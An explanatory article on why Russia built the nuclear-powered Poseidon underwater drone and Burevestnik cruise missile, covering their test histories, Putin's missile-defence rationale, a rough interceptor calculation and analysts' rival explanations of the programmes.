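# Why Russia Built Poseidon and Burevestnik: Its Stated Reasons and What Analysts Make of Them

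## What are Poseidon and Burevestnik, and how far have they got?

Russia designed Poseidon and Burevestnik to run on small nuclear reactors and carry nuclear warheads. Poseidon is an underwater drone, similar to an enormous torpedo, that a submarine releases at sea. Burevestnik, whose name means "storm petrel" and which NATO calls Skyfall, is a cruise missile, which flies under engine power all the way to its target. President Vladimir Putin presented both weapons in a speech in March 2018. A reactor can run for a very long time without new fuel, so in principle either weapon could cross an ocean and still have enough range to take an indirect route to its target. By December 2026 Russia said it had tested both, but neither appears to have entered regular service.

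### How they travel

Most of Russia's long-range nuclear warheads are on ballistic missiles. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia deploys about 892 warheads on land-based ballistic missiles and 704 on submarine-launched ones, against about 200 at bomber bases. A ballistic missile fires its rocket motors for the first few minutes, then coasts through space and falls back along an arc that depends on its speed and direction when the motors cut out. A flight between continents takes about half an hour. Once radar detects a warhead on that arc, the defender can calculate where it will be minutes later and aim an interceptor there, although decoys and manoeuvring warheads make this harder.

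Burevestnik is launched from the ground and flies low. The commentator Ajay Kothari puts its cruising height at roughly 50 to 100 metres in InoSMI's *В США признали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Washington Examiner opinion piece. At that height, the curve of the Earth hides it from distant ground radar. A typical ground radar detects a cruise missile only at about 40 kilometres, according to *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in a little over two minutes. Cruise missiles are also hard to detect with infrared satellites because they give off little heat against the ground below.

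An ordinary cruise missile burns more fuel when it flies low, because the air is denser and drag is higher. A reactor removes that problem. Defenders could still shoot the missile down, and CSIS points out that they have shot down large numbers of cruise missiles in Ukraine, Israel and the Red Sea. Burevestnik is also slow. The figures Russia gave for its longest flight imply a speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner. At that speed, it would take seven and a half hours to reach a target 7,000 kilometres away.

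Russia has kept Burevestnik's engine secret, but outsiders have a fair idea of the design. A jet engine draws in air, heats it and expels it from the back; a nuclear jet heats the air with a reactor instead of burning fuel. An analyst quoted by Brumfiel and Jin (2026), in *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous*, called the weapon "almost certainly a terrible idea" but "not an impossible idea". In June 2026 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a model of how the missile flies. According to Kothari's summary, they inferred a high subsonic speed from the missile's shape. They thought the engine was most likely a turbojet, in which a fan-like compressor squeezes the incoming air, with a reactor core about 50 centimetres across.

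The team could not tell whether the air passes through the reactor or picks up its heat through a separate circuit. Air that passes through a reactor core can carry radioactive material out over people living under the flight path. The United States faced the same problem with Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile it worked on from 1957 to 1964. Its engineers ran the engine successfully on the ground, CSIS notes, but the government cancelled the project over unresolved safety and environmental concerns.

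Poseidon avoids the ballistic arc by travelling under water. A submarine launches it with a booster engine, and the drone's own reactor then powers it. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives its length as 24 metres, its reported range as 10,000 kilometres and its reported maximum depth as 1,000 metres, a depth that could put it beyond the reach of conventional anti-submarine weapons. Its main targets would be on the coasts of the United States, though a Russian naval campaigner has also mentioned groups of warships as targets. Kristensen and colleagues mention rumours of a multi-megaton warhead. One megaton is more than sixty times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

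Poseidon, too, has the drawback of being slow. Even at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, which is fast for anything under water, it would take more than four days to travel 10,000 kilometres. That makes it of little use for a surprise attack on missiles that can launch within minutes.

### Retaliation, missile defence and the ABM Treaty

Nilsen describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, meant for use after the first exchange of warheads in a nuclear war. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If rivals know that a state has this capability, the state can worry less about a surprise attack, because the attacker would expect devastating retaliation.

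Such a state still has to think about a counterforce strike, which is an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. A counterforce strike, nuclear or conventional, is a disarming strike if it leaves the other side too few weapons to retaliate effectively. Submarines that hide and missiles that move on trucks exist largely to make a disarming strike impossible.

Missile defence systems detect and shoot down missiles after launch. A system too limited to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, so the other side can see it as preparation for one. Russia's ballistic missiles carry roughly 1,600 warheads, and a hundred interceptors would make little difference against all of them. But if a counterforce strike had already destroyed 95 per cent, a figure chosen purely for illustration, about 80 warheads would be left, and the same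 hundred interceptors could matter a great deal.

Strategists use "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Russian officials and writers often use it more broadly, to include parity with the United States.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to settle the problem of missile defences with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It prohibited each country from defending its whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles. Each could protect its capital and one missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, but a 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It did not restrict air defences against bombers and cruise missiles.

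President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002. According to CSIS, it withdrew to build a homeland defence against "rogue states", not to defeat Russia's arsenal.

### Burevestnik's test record

Putin first claimed success in the 2018 speech. He said that Russia had successfully launched the nuclear-powered missile at the end of 2017, and he showed the deputies footage of a missile launch, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Presidential pronouncements* (2023).

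Outside sources, however, have reported mostly failures. By 2021, every earlier test had reportedly ended in a crash, according to The Moscow Times' *Satellite Imagery Shows Russia Readying ‘Burevestnik’ Nuclear Missile Test* (2021). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, counts at least 13 tests since 2016, with two partial successes. Cole (2026), in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, was still citing that count in November 2026.

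That tally is probably too low now. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) attributes the same figures to US intelligence and Western analysts, and dates them to 2019. If that date is right, they exclude Russia's test flights since then.

The worst accident happened on 8 August 2019 near Nyonoksa, a test site on the White Sea in northern Russia, when an explosion killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. According to The Insider, two more people, reportedly soldiers, died later, probably of acute radiation sickness, and radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk rose sharply for a time. Kristensen and colleagues attribute the explosion to a failed attempt to recover a test missile that had fallen into the sea. The Insider says only that people commonly link the explosion to Burevestnik.

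In October 2023 Putin announced another successful test of Burevestnik and said that mass production would soon begin, but gave no details. Two years later he asked the armed forces to work out how they might use the weapon.

That request followed the most important flight so far. On 26 October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, reported from the official transcript that Gerasimov also said the missile had carried out all its planned manoeuvres.

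Norway's intelligence chief, Vice Admiral Nils Andreas Stensønes, confirmed that Russia had launched the missile from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago (Vialko, *Norwegian intelligence reveals launch site of Russia's Burevestnik missile*). He did not confirm the distance or duration of the flight, so those figures remain Russian claims.

Circumstantial evidence supports them. The Barents Observer's *No radiation measured in Norway after Putin's Burevestnik missile* reports that Russia had closed a large area around the archipelago to aircraft that day and had stationed ships from the test programme on both sides of it. *Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Reported to Have Flown Across Arctic*, from the trade publication Defense-Aerospace, says the pattern fits a missile circling over Arctic waters close to its launch site. A missile could cover 14,000 kilometres that way without leaving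 the test area, though the closures don't prove that this one did. Cole reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, judged that this appeared to be the first successful long-endurance test.

Radiation monitoring does not settle the matter either. Norway measured no abnormal radiation after the flight. Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst who follows the tests through open sources, told The Insider that he knew of no international network that had detected radiation after the flights at Novaya Zemlya. He added that this does not prove the missile leaves no radioactive trail, since detection also depends on the wind.

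On 4 November 2025 Putin gave awards to the scientists behind both weapons and, according to Cole, announced that the weapons were ready for deployment. This is hard to reconcile with his statement nine days earlier that "substantial work has to be done" before Burevestnik could go on combat duty.

The best physical sign of deployment is a construction site beside Vologda-20, a national warhead store about 360 kilometres north of Moscow. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the US research organisation CNA, identified the site in 2024 as a possible Burevestnik base. The site has nine launch pads in three groups, and roads connect it to the warhead bunkers. Kristensen and colleagues call this highly unusual, because Russia does not normally put launchers next to stored warheads. Work began in 2021, and by March 2026 builders had finished four of nine suspected launcher garages. Russian state media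 have also reported that existing launchers for the Iskander and Oreshnik, two shorter-range ballistic missiles, could be modified to fire Burevestnik.

Russia then prepared for another round of tests. In August 2026 satellite images showed two Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles in flight and record test data, at Rogachevo air base on Novaya Zemlya, along with an A-50U radar plane. Support ships sailed to positions east and west of the archipelago's northern island and then turned back, which Iversen took for a rehearsal. "Everything now seems to be in place for actual flight tests," he told The Insider. On 25 September, Kothari's article still described the tests as upcoming. No public report of a launch seems to have followed, and Cole's survey of 25 November gives the October 2025 flight as the latest. Russia could have launched a missile without announcing it, since it waited five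 days before it spoke about the 2025 flight.

### Poseidon and its submarines

Poseidon's test record is shorter, and outsiders can check even less of it. Underwater trials began in December 2018, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Russia apparently called off a test in November 2022, reportedly ejected a mock-up from a submarine in January 2023, and may have tried again that June.

The next test came in late October 2025. Cole dates it to 29 October, but the Arms Control Association says it was announced that day, so the test may have been earlier. Putin said that for the first time the crew had launched the drone from a submarine and started its reactor, which ran "for a certain period of time". He did not say how long that was or how far the drone travelled. Kristensen and colleagues did not believe the weapon was operational in March 2026, and they say its delivery to the navy is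 scheduled for 2027.

Two submarines, *Belgorod* and *Khabarovsk*, can reportedly carry six Poseidons each. *Belgorod* joined the navy in July 2022 and has taken the weapon into Arctic waters for testing. *Khabarovsk* is the first of a class built to carry Poseidon. The shipyard in Severodvinsk began building it in July 2014 for delivery in 2020, but did not launch it until 1 November 2025. It first put to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs that Nilsen cites; neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage.

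Kristensen and colleagues cite a plan under which a second boat of the class, *Orenburg*, is due in 2027, but Nilsen reports that its construction began only in 2025. *Khabarovsk* took more than eleven years from the start of construction to launch, so the 2027 date looks very optimistic. *Khabarovsk* will go to the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is building a dedicated facility for Poseidon.

In July 2026 Putin said that Russia was working towards completing Poseidon and putting it on combat duty, a weaker claim than his announcement the previous November that it was ready. The remark appears in *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026), a 30 October report from the Chinese service of Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. In the same report, Vladimir Maltsev, the head of a civic group that supports the fleet, said that *Khabarovsk* would soon join the navy but gave no date.

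## What reasons has Russia given?

The main reason Putin has given for both weapons is that the United States is building missile defences and Russia needs something that can get past them. He explained this most fully in his annual address to parliament on 1 March 2018, 17 days before a presidential election. *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* (Coalson and Schreck, 2018) gives the Kremlin's English text with annotations.

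### The argument of the 2018 address

Putin spent most of the address on pensions, housing, roads and hospitals, and turned to new weapons only near the end, beginning with the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty had confined each side's defences to one area, so any attacker knew it was open to retaliation, which kept both sides from using nuclear weapons recklessly. This is the standard argument for the treaty, and many American supporters of arms control would make it too.

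He then turned to the US withdrawal, which he wrongly said Washington had announced in 2000. According to Putin, Russia first tried to talk the Americans out of leaving and then offered to work with them on missile defence, but they rejected every proposal. They told Russia that the system was not directed against it and that Russia could do as it pleased. Putin blamed this on Russia's weakness after the Soviet collapse, saying Washington saw no point in reckoning with a country whose economy and army seemed unlikely to recover.

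Putin did propose a joint system in Azerbaijan in 2007, but Coalson and Schreck write in their notes that Moscow did not expect the offer to succeed. In 2016 the US ambassador, John Tefft, said it was Russia that had walked out of talks on NATO's missile defences in Europe.

Putin next discussed New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but set no limit on interceptors. While the number of missiles fell, Putin said, the United States allowed "constant, uncontrolled growth" in the number of weapons that could shoot them down. He listed sites in Alaska and California, two more in Romania and Poland, plans for Japan and South Korea, and 35 warships. If Russia did nothing, he said, its arsenal would eventually lose all its value, because "all of our missiles could simply be intercepted".

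The United States had designed its missile defences mainly against weapons on ballistic paths, so Russia had developed some that do not follow such paths. Burevestnik would fly low, take an unpredictable route and go around the interceptors, as Putin showed in an animation. He also called it invincible against all existing and future air defences. This much broader claim is doubtful because defenders regularly shoot down cruise missiles.

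Minutes earlier, Putin had said that all of Russia's intercontinental missiles already carried "highly effective but modestly priced" equipment for getting past missile defences, and that Sarmat, a new heavy ballistic missile, could beat even the most advanced defences. If he was right, Russia could already get through with ordinary missiles, and it is not obvious why it also needed a nuclear-powered one. The claims fit together best if the new weapons are a hedge against a threat that does not yet exist but might emerge.

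Missile defence explains Poseidon less well. Putin had presented all the new weapons as a response to it, but he introduced the underwater drone as part of "another common trend in the world", the development of unmanned weapons. He said it could carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, and that its targets would include aircraft carrier groups, coastal fortifications and infrastructure. Missile defences do not protect an aircraft carrier from a torpedo, so at least one of those uses has little to do with the ABM Treaty.

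Putin also said the new weapons would make it militarily pointless to deploy missile defences or to move NATO's infrastructure closer to Russia's border. Dawn's *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says* reports that he has presented both systems as a response to NATO's eastward enlargement as well as to missile defence. He did not explain how a weapon that evades interceptors would counter enlargement, other than by making Russia more frightening in general.

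### The call for talks

Putin's second stated purpose for announcing the weapons was to get the United States to negotiate. Russia had spoken openly about its plans for years, he said, mainly to encourage its partners to hold talks, but nobody had wanted to listen. He then told them, "So listen now." He ended the military part of the address by offering to negotiate a new system of international security.

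In 2018, as proof that Russia had given early warning, Putin quoted what he had told reporters after a nuclear exercise in 2004. He had said that Russia would soon receive hypersonic weapons able to strike at intercontinental range and to change height and course in flight. He connected those remarks to Avangard, a gliding warhead that a ballistic missile carries up and releases. They do not describe Burevestnik, which flies more slowly than sound, or Poseidon, which travels underwater. The remarks are decent evidence that Russia was working on ways around missile defence by 2004, but they do not show that either nuclear-powered weapon had even been planned by then.

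Russia's conduct that month did not entirely match the invitation. Reif (2018), in *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*, reported that the two countries had scheduled talks on strategic stability in Vienna for 7 and 8 March. Russia pulled out, citing an American decision to cancel a meeting on cybersecurity. In an NBC interview on the day of the address, Putin said he was willing to discuss extending New START. He added that cutting missiles and warheads was no longer "highly critical" for Russia, now that it had weapons that could easily get through missile defences. He may well have wanted talks, but he was also saying that Russia had less need of the arms reductions that earlier talks had produced.

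### AI and the tracking of Russian forces

The danger Putin described in the address was that interceptors could stop Russian missiles in flight. He did not mention counterforce sensing, which means finding and tracking hidden or mobile nuclear forces well enough to attack them, or suggest that the United States might locate Russia's truck-mounted missiles or submarines.

He mentioned artificial intelligence twice, both times in the domestic part. He wanted Russia to use it to streamline logistics, and he wanted lawmakers to remove legal barriers to it and to robots, driverless vehicles and online commerce. He also warned that countries that fall behind in technology lose security and eventually sovereignty, but he was talking about jobs, talent and economic growth.

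This is weaker evidence than it may look, because a president who feared that an enemy could find his submarines would have good reason not to announce it on television. Still, any evidence that Putin had this fear has to come from somewhere other than his best-known explanation of these weapons.

### Could interceptors stop Russia's missiles?

A simple sum gives a rough test of Putin's claim that the United States could one day intercept everything:

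Warheads that arrive = N × s − I ÷ k

Here N is the number of deployed warheads, s is the share that survives a first strike, I is the number of interceptors, and k is the number the defender fires at each warhead. If the result is negative, no warheads get through. The formula favors the defender because it ignores decoys and assumes that every group of k interceptors destroys its target.

N is 1,596, the number of ballistic-missile warheads that Kristensen and colleagues estimate. The value of I is 44, the usual public count of long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. The value of k is assumed to be four, since four shots at each warhead would allow for misses.

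If an American first strike destroyed nine-tenths of the Russian force, about 160 warheads would survive. If the 44 interceptors stopped 11 of them, about 149 would arrive. If every interceptor hit, about 116 would still arrive. If a tenth of the roughly 200 weapons at bomber bases also survived, about 20 more would arrive in either case, because bombers carry cruise missiles and these interceptors only work against warheads in space.

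The ships and European bases on Putin's list have other interceptors, mainly for use against shorter-range missiles, and the United States could build many more of every kind. The table shows the effect of having more interceptors if the defender fires four at each warhead.

| Interceptors | Warheads that arrive with no first strike | If 10% survive a first strike | If 1% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
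| 44 | 1,585 | 149 | 5 |
| 500 | 1,471 | 35 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,346 | 0 | 0 |

Taken literally, Putin's claim was far from true. To stop Russia's whole force without striking first, the United States would need about 6,400 interceptors. Reif judged in 2018 that US defences were too limited to be effective against Russia's arsenal. If Russia can already get through those defences, another way of doing so adds little. Jim Mattis, then US defense secretary, said that the new weapons would "not change at all the strategic balance".

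Russia replies that future defences would only have to stop the Russian weapons that survived a first strike. PBS's *Putin boasts about new nuclear powered missile* attributes this fear to Russian military planners, and Reif describes a version in which the strike would also use American conventional weapons.

This reply fits the numbers much better. If a tenth of the warheads survived a first strike, about 640 interceptors could stop them, and if only one in a hundred survived, 64 could. But with today's 44 interceptors, the United States would have to destroy more than 99 per cent of Russia's ballistic-missile warheads in the first strike before it could hope to stop the rest.

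Interceptors in space would change the calculation in both directions. An interceptor in orbit might hit a missile while its motors were still burning, before it released its warheads. The Bulava, Russia's newest submarine-launched missile, can carry up to six warheads, so one hit could destroy all six. But interceptors in low orbit constantly move around the Earth, so only the small share close enough to a given launch would count towards I.

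Poseidon and Burevestnik would help Russia against better interceptors by avoiding them, but not obviously against a better first strike, which they would still have to survive. A submarine in harbour with six Poseidons aboard is as easy to destroy as one with ballistic missiles, and the suspected Burevestnik base is next to a warhead store that American planners have surely known about for years.

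### From the Status-6 slide to Golden Dome

Poseidon became public more than two years before the address. In November 2015, Russian television showed a slide about the weapon, under the name "Ocean Multipurpose System Status-6", while covering a meeting between Putin and his defence chiefs. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Unveils Array of Nuclear ‘Super Weapons’ Aimed at US* (2018) called the leak apparently deliberate and gave the warhead's reported yield as up to 100 megatons. Experts cited by Dawn have since estimated two megatons.

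The slide gave the weapon's purpose as wrecking an enemy's coastal economy and contaminating the area with radioactivity for a long time. This stated purpose did not include overcoming missile defence, but at the same meeting Putin complained about the American missile shield and promised strike weapons that could penetrate any such defence. Overcoming missile defence was therefore already the official reason when the weapon first appeared in public, and Putin did not invent it for the 2018 election.

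In his 2018 address, Putin insisted that the new weapons were not Soviet leftovers, though he granted that their designers had used some earlier ideas. Eurasia Daily Monitor argued that all of them seem to go back to projects from the 1980s, when Moscow was looking for answers to President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield partly based in space. If so, missile defence would still be the reason for the weapons, but their history would begin before the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

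When Russia announced the tests of October 2025, officials again stressed that the weapons could evade defences. Gerasimov told Putin that Burevestnik's manoeuvres had shown a "high capability to evade missile-defense and air-defense systems", according to the transcript quoted in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025). Putin said that nobody was likely to find a way to intercept Poseidon in the near future, the state news agency TASS reported in *Putin awards developers of Burevestnik and Poseidon*.

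Putin also called Burevestnik a unique product that no other country has, and recalled that even high-level experts had once told him it was not yet achievable (TASS's *Russia’s Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile has no world analogues*). At the award ceremony in early November, he presented the programmes as almost routine, saying that Russia was threatening nobody and was developing its nuclear forces just as other nuclear powers do (Interfax's *Russia not threatening anyone, developing its nuclear potential*, 2025). He described the two weapons as "work announced a long time ago".

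By then Putin could also cite a new American project, Golden Dome. This is the Trump administration's planned multi-layer missile defence of the United States, which would include interceptors in space. On 22 September 2025, a month before the Burevestnik test, Putin said that space-based interceptors "could nullify our efforts to maintain the status quo" in strategic weapons and that Russia would respond. CSIS points out that he did not mention Golden Dome when he announced the test.

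Russia can now point to Golden Dome, a plan for defences on a much larger scale than 44 interceptors, which it could not do in 2018. The plan cannot explain why Russia started either programme, because Burevestnik had been in testing since 2016, but it may at most be a reason to finish them. Golden Dome is also still at an early stage. In August 2026 Vesti, the Russian state broadcaster's news site, reported that contractors had completed a first round of tests, which covered sending data from sensors to an interceptor and demonstrating its propulsion.

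Another part of the 2018 argument no longer applies. New START expired in February 2026, so Russia no longer has to hold its warheads at a fixed number while the United States adds interceptors. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by loading extra warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. That would offset many interceptors without any new kind of weapon. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the old limits for another year. Washington declined, but Moscow has indicated that it will stay within the limits for now.

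Russian officials do not seem to have publicly tied either weapon to Golden Dome in 2026. The clearest link comes from Igor Korotchenko, who edits the magazine *National Defence* and holds no government post. He told Vesti on 26 August that because Golden Dome is mainly meant to intercept missiles from low orbit, Russia is testing something that flies low and is hard to see. Nikolaev (2026) repeats the older reason in *Washington Examiner*, a Vesti article about the American paper of that name, which traces Russia's nuclear modernisation to the US exit from the ABM Treaty.

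In 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, departed further from the missile-defence case than any other official. Vesti reported that he said in late July that Moscow should keep living conditions in Britain as difficult as possible, and that Poseidon was the best tool for doing so. Britain has no defence against intercontinental missiles, so the missile-defence case does not explain why Russia would need Poseidon against it.

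## What do analysts think drove the two programmes?

Most analysts accept that American missile defence played some part in both programmes. They disagree about whether it worried Russia's leaders so much that they ordered the weapons, or mainly gave weapon designers a good argument for projects they already wanted to build. Several also see other motives, such as prestige and the 2018 election.

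Nobody outside the Russian government knows for certain. *Russia's Exotic Nuclear Weapons and Implications for the United States and NATO* (Kroenig, Massa and Trotti, 2020) reports on a one-day workshop where the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked specialists why Putin was building the new systems. After much discussion the group was still "somewhat perplexed", especially about the two nuclear-powered ones. The report lists eleven possible motives. The specialists thought the most important were a genuine fear that Russia could lose its ability to retaliate and a wish to look like a great power at home and abroad.

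### The industry's part

Pavel Podvig, an independent researcher in Geneva, gives the largest role to the design bureaus, the organisations that develop Russia's weapons. In *Russia's Current Nuclear Modernization and Arms Control* (2018), he writes that the bureaus usually come up with the ideas, that the Ministry of Defence's role is mostly to approve or reject them, and that cost rarely decides the matter. After the United States left the ABM Treaty, one of the strongest arguments a bureau could make for a new weapon was that it would beat missile defences. Podvig calls this one of the main reasons virtually all new projects won approval.

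He doesn't think the danger was real. He argues that the American system is meant for simple attacks by other countries and cannot cope with the countermeasures that every Russian missile carries.

Podvig's best example is Avangard, the gliding warhead. A bureau called NPO Mashinostroyenia began work on it in 1987 and lost the project when the Soviet Union broke up. In 2004 the bureau flew the glider again in a demonstration, stressing its ability to get through missile defences, and the state then took up the project. He thinks the bureau almost certainly used its own resources to get that far.

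The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile shield that Reagan proposed in 1983, is a precedent. Podvig reconstructed it in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* from the papers of a senior Communist Party adviser. A Soviet commission concluded that even prototypes of the beam weapons in the American plan were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry still put together a huge response, which the leadership approved in July 1985. One of its two main programmes included virtually every Soviet space launcher and satellite project then under way, along with the Mir space station. Mir had little to do with Reagan's shield, but being labelled part of the response probably made its funding more reliable.

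The same history shows the limits of lobbying. By 1987 Soviet leaders wanted an arms control agreement, so they removed the weapon experiments from a spacecraft built to test parts of a space laser, and work on the laser project soon stopped. Russia also left two missiles, Barguzin and Rubezh, out of its 2018–2027 armament programme, although both the industry and the military had supported them. But after Putin's address, the finance minister said the programme already covered further work on the weapons Putin had shown, which included Poseidon and Burevestnik. Burevestnik then kept its funding despite repeated crashes and the deaths at Nyonoksa. Someone at the top evidently wanted these weapons, whoever first proposed them.

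Podvig's detailed cases are also Avangard and Sarmat. Neither Poseidon nor Burevestnik is known to have had an equivalent of the 2004 demonstration. A bureau might pay for a glider flight itself, but it seems less likely to pay for a flying reactor or a purpose-built submarine. The Novator bureau may connect Podvig's argument to Burevestnik. He blames the 9M729, a cruise missile that Washington said broke a treaty on intermediate-range weapons, on the freedom Novator was given. Cooper (2018), in *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, thinks Novator probably also developed the missile used in Burevestnik's tests.

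Julian Cooper, a specialist on the Russian defence industry, doubts the lobbying account. He quotes the analyst Pavel Baev, who wrote that the bureaus had sold Putin "innovative" projects from the 1980s, and warns against assuming that Russian arms makers behave like American ones. He thinks it more likely that the leadership asked the Defence Ministry and the General Staff for ways to beat a future American missile defence, and that these two bodies drew on work they knew the industry had done. He cites no order or meeting to support this.

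Podvig was still sceptical of Burevestnik in 2025. He said in Kyiv Independent's *From Poseidon to Kinzhal* that a slow missile that flies for 10 or 15 hours gives defenders time to detect it, and that its military usefulness is "really not very high". That may be why no other country has built one. Such limited usefulness is roughly what one would expect if designers had too much say. But in the same article Podvig said that Russia introduced these weapons to show it could still retaliate, which is much closer to Putin's own explanation.

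### Threats as the main driver

Hanna Notte, Sarah Bidgood, Nikolai Sokov, Michael Duitsman and William Potter reached a different conclusion in a 2021 article in the *Nonproliferation Review*. They compared five weapons: Poseidon, Burevestnik, Avangard, the air-launched missile Kinzhal and the anti-ship missile Tsirkon. They used a "structured, focused comparison", which meant asking the same questions about each weapon. These covered the foreign threat, the available Soviet research, the support from industry and politicians, and the expected benefits. They drew on Russian-language publications, declassified intelligence documents and commercial satellite images.

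Alvira (2022) reports in *Russia's novel strategic weapons* that foreign threats lay behind all five weapons. Avangard and Burevestnik were responses to American missile defence, while Kinzhal and Tsirkon seem to have come from a wish to match American precision weapons. Alvira also reports that internal factors affected how far and how fast each project went, and which Soviet research it drew on. Projects advanced further when design bureaus and other companies cooperated.

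This explanation fits Poseidon less well. Russia may have conceived it to discourage the United States from building more missile defences, but later descriptions called it a "multipurpose system" for use against ships and submarines as well as coasts. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the slide shown on television in 2015 already called the weapon an "Ocean Multipurpose System", even though the only purpose it listed was wrecking a coastline.

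Podvig and the Notte group both accept that missile defence and industry mattered. Notte and her colleagues think the perceived threat drove the innovation and industry shaped the result, while Podvig thinks industry drove it and the threat helped decide which proposals won. His point that American defences posed no realistic danger doesn't count against the Notte group, because they are writing about what Russian leaders feared, whether or not the danger was real.

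So the dispute is largely about whether the government asked for these weapons or the design bureaus proposed them first, and public evidence does little to settle it. A bureau that knows how to sell a weapon will describe it as an answer to whatever worries the Kremlin, so official statements would look much the same whether that worry or the bureau's salesmanship produced the weapon. A document showing that the military had asked for a nuclear-powered missile before anyone offered one would help a lot, but none is public.

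Russia signed two major arms reduction treaties after the ABM Treaty ended, as Kroenig and colleagues point out, which is one reason to doubt that its fear was overwhelming. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might have been less willing to cap its warheads.

### Start dates and Soviet forerunners

No public document gives a start date for either programme, but later events limit how late each could have begun. The shipyard began building *Khabarovsk* in July 2014. If the navy meant it to carry Poseidon from the start, work on Poseidon was already under way by then. Cooper traces the first press report of Poseidon to August 2015, three months before the television slide. Burevestnik was in testing by 2016, and a reactor small enough to fly would have taken years to develop.

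These dates are consistent with Putin's claim that the weapons followed the American withdrawal in 2002, though they don't prove it. They do rule out the 2018 election and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as reasons for starting either programme.

The ideas behind both weapons date from the Cold War. Soviet engineers worked on nuclear engines for bombers and cruise missiles at around the time of the American Project Pluto. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that in the early 1960s he thought of a giant nuclear-powered torpedo with a 100-megaton warhead for use against ports. He dropped the idea after a rear admiral reacted with disgust.

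According to Cooper, specialists generally agree that some of Putin's new weapons began in the 1980s as part of the Soviet answer to SDI. This origin is well documented for Avangard, whose glider flew twice in 1990, but not for Poseidon or Burevestnik. The Soviet programmes that Podvig describes from the archive include gliding warheads and new low-flying cruise missiles, but no nuclear-powered missile or underwater drone. Cooper suspects that SDI may have prompted development work on Poseidon and Burevestnik, but cites no document that shows it.

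Putin's denial that the weapons were Soviet leftovers is therefore wrong about Avangard but more plausible for Poseidon and Burevestnik. The basic concepts behind the latter two date from the 1950s and 1960s, but nobody has shown that Russia inherited a working project for either. Putin also said that Poseidon's reactor had a hundredth the volume of a modern nuclear submarine's power unit, and that engineers had finished testing it only in December 2017. If that is true, Poseidon's most difficult component is new.

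### A hedge against future defences

Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military at the Carnegie Endowment, treats the weapons as a hedge. Kofman (2026) writes in *Running to Stand Still* that Russia has already spent billions guarding against missile defences that the United States has not yet developed. He calls Poseidon a "boutique capability" that gives Russia another option for a second or third strike, threatening coastal cities that survived the ballistic missiles. He doubts that Russia will build all four submarines it plans for Poseidon and isn't sure it can produce Burevestnik in significant numbers.

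This explains why a country whose missiles can already get through American defences would want another way to do it. Weapons like these take well over a decade to develop, so a government that waited for the American shield to work would start too late. Tom Plant of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London made the same argument the day after Putin's address. He said in RUSI's *Putin shows new Russian nuclear weapons* (2018) that Russia was looking for ways to defeat those defences as they "may become".

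Some Russian experts agree. An article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, describes both weapons as a response to "day-after-tomorrow" air and missile defences, and concedes that Russia's existing nuclear forces are enough to destroy any adversary today and tomorrow. That means Russia did not need either weapon to keep its second-strike capability in the near term.

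Kofman's view of what Poseidon is for has changed little since March 2018, when he called it a revenge weapon for a war that Russia had already lost, according to romeosquared.eu's *Kofman's look at Putin's new weapon announcements* (2018). But his emphasis on the cause has changed. In a passage from the same month that Cooper quotes, Kofman wrote that "various industries in Russia seem to have sold the government on boutique weapons". His 2026 article stresses the hedge and does not repeat the point about salesmanship. The two explanations are easy to reconcile, since industry could have sold the weapons as a hedge against a threat decades away, which nobody can prove will never arrive.

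Russia had cheaper hedges, however. Kofman himself says that Russia can respond to changes in American forces at fairly low cost by loading more warheads onto existing missiles. Kroenig and colleagues ask why Russia did not simply build more ordinary missiles. They suggest that it may have wanted several different kinds of weapon, so that no single American advance could defeat them all, or that it may have wanted weapons that did not count towards New START's limits.

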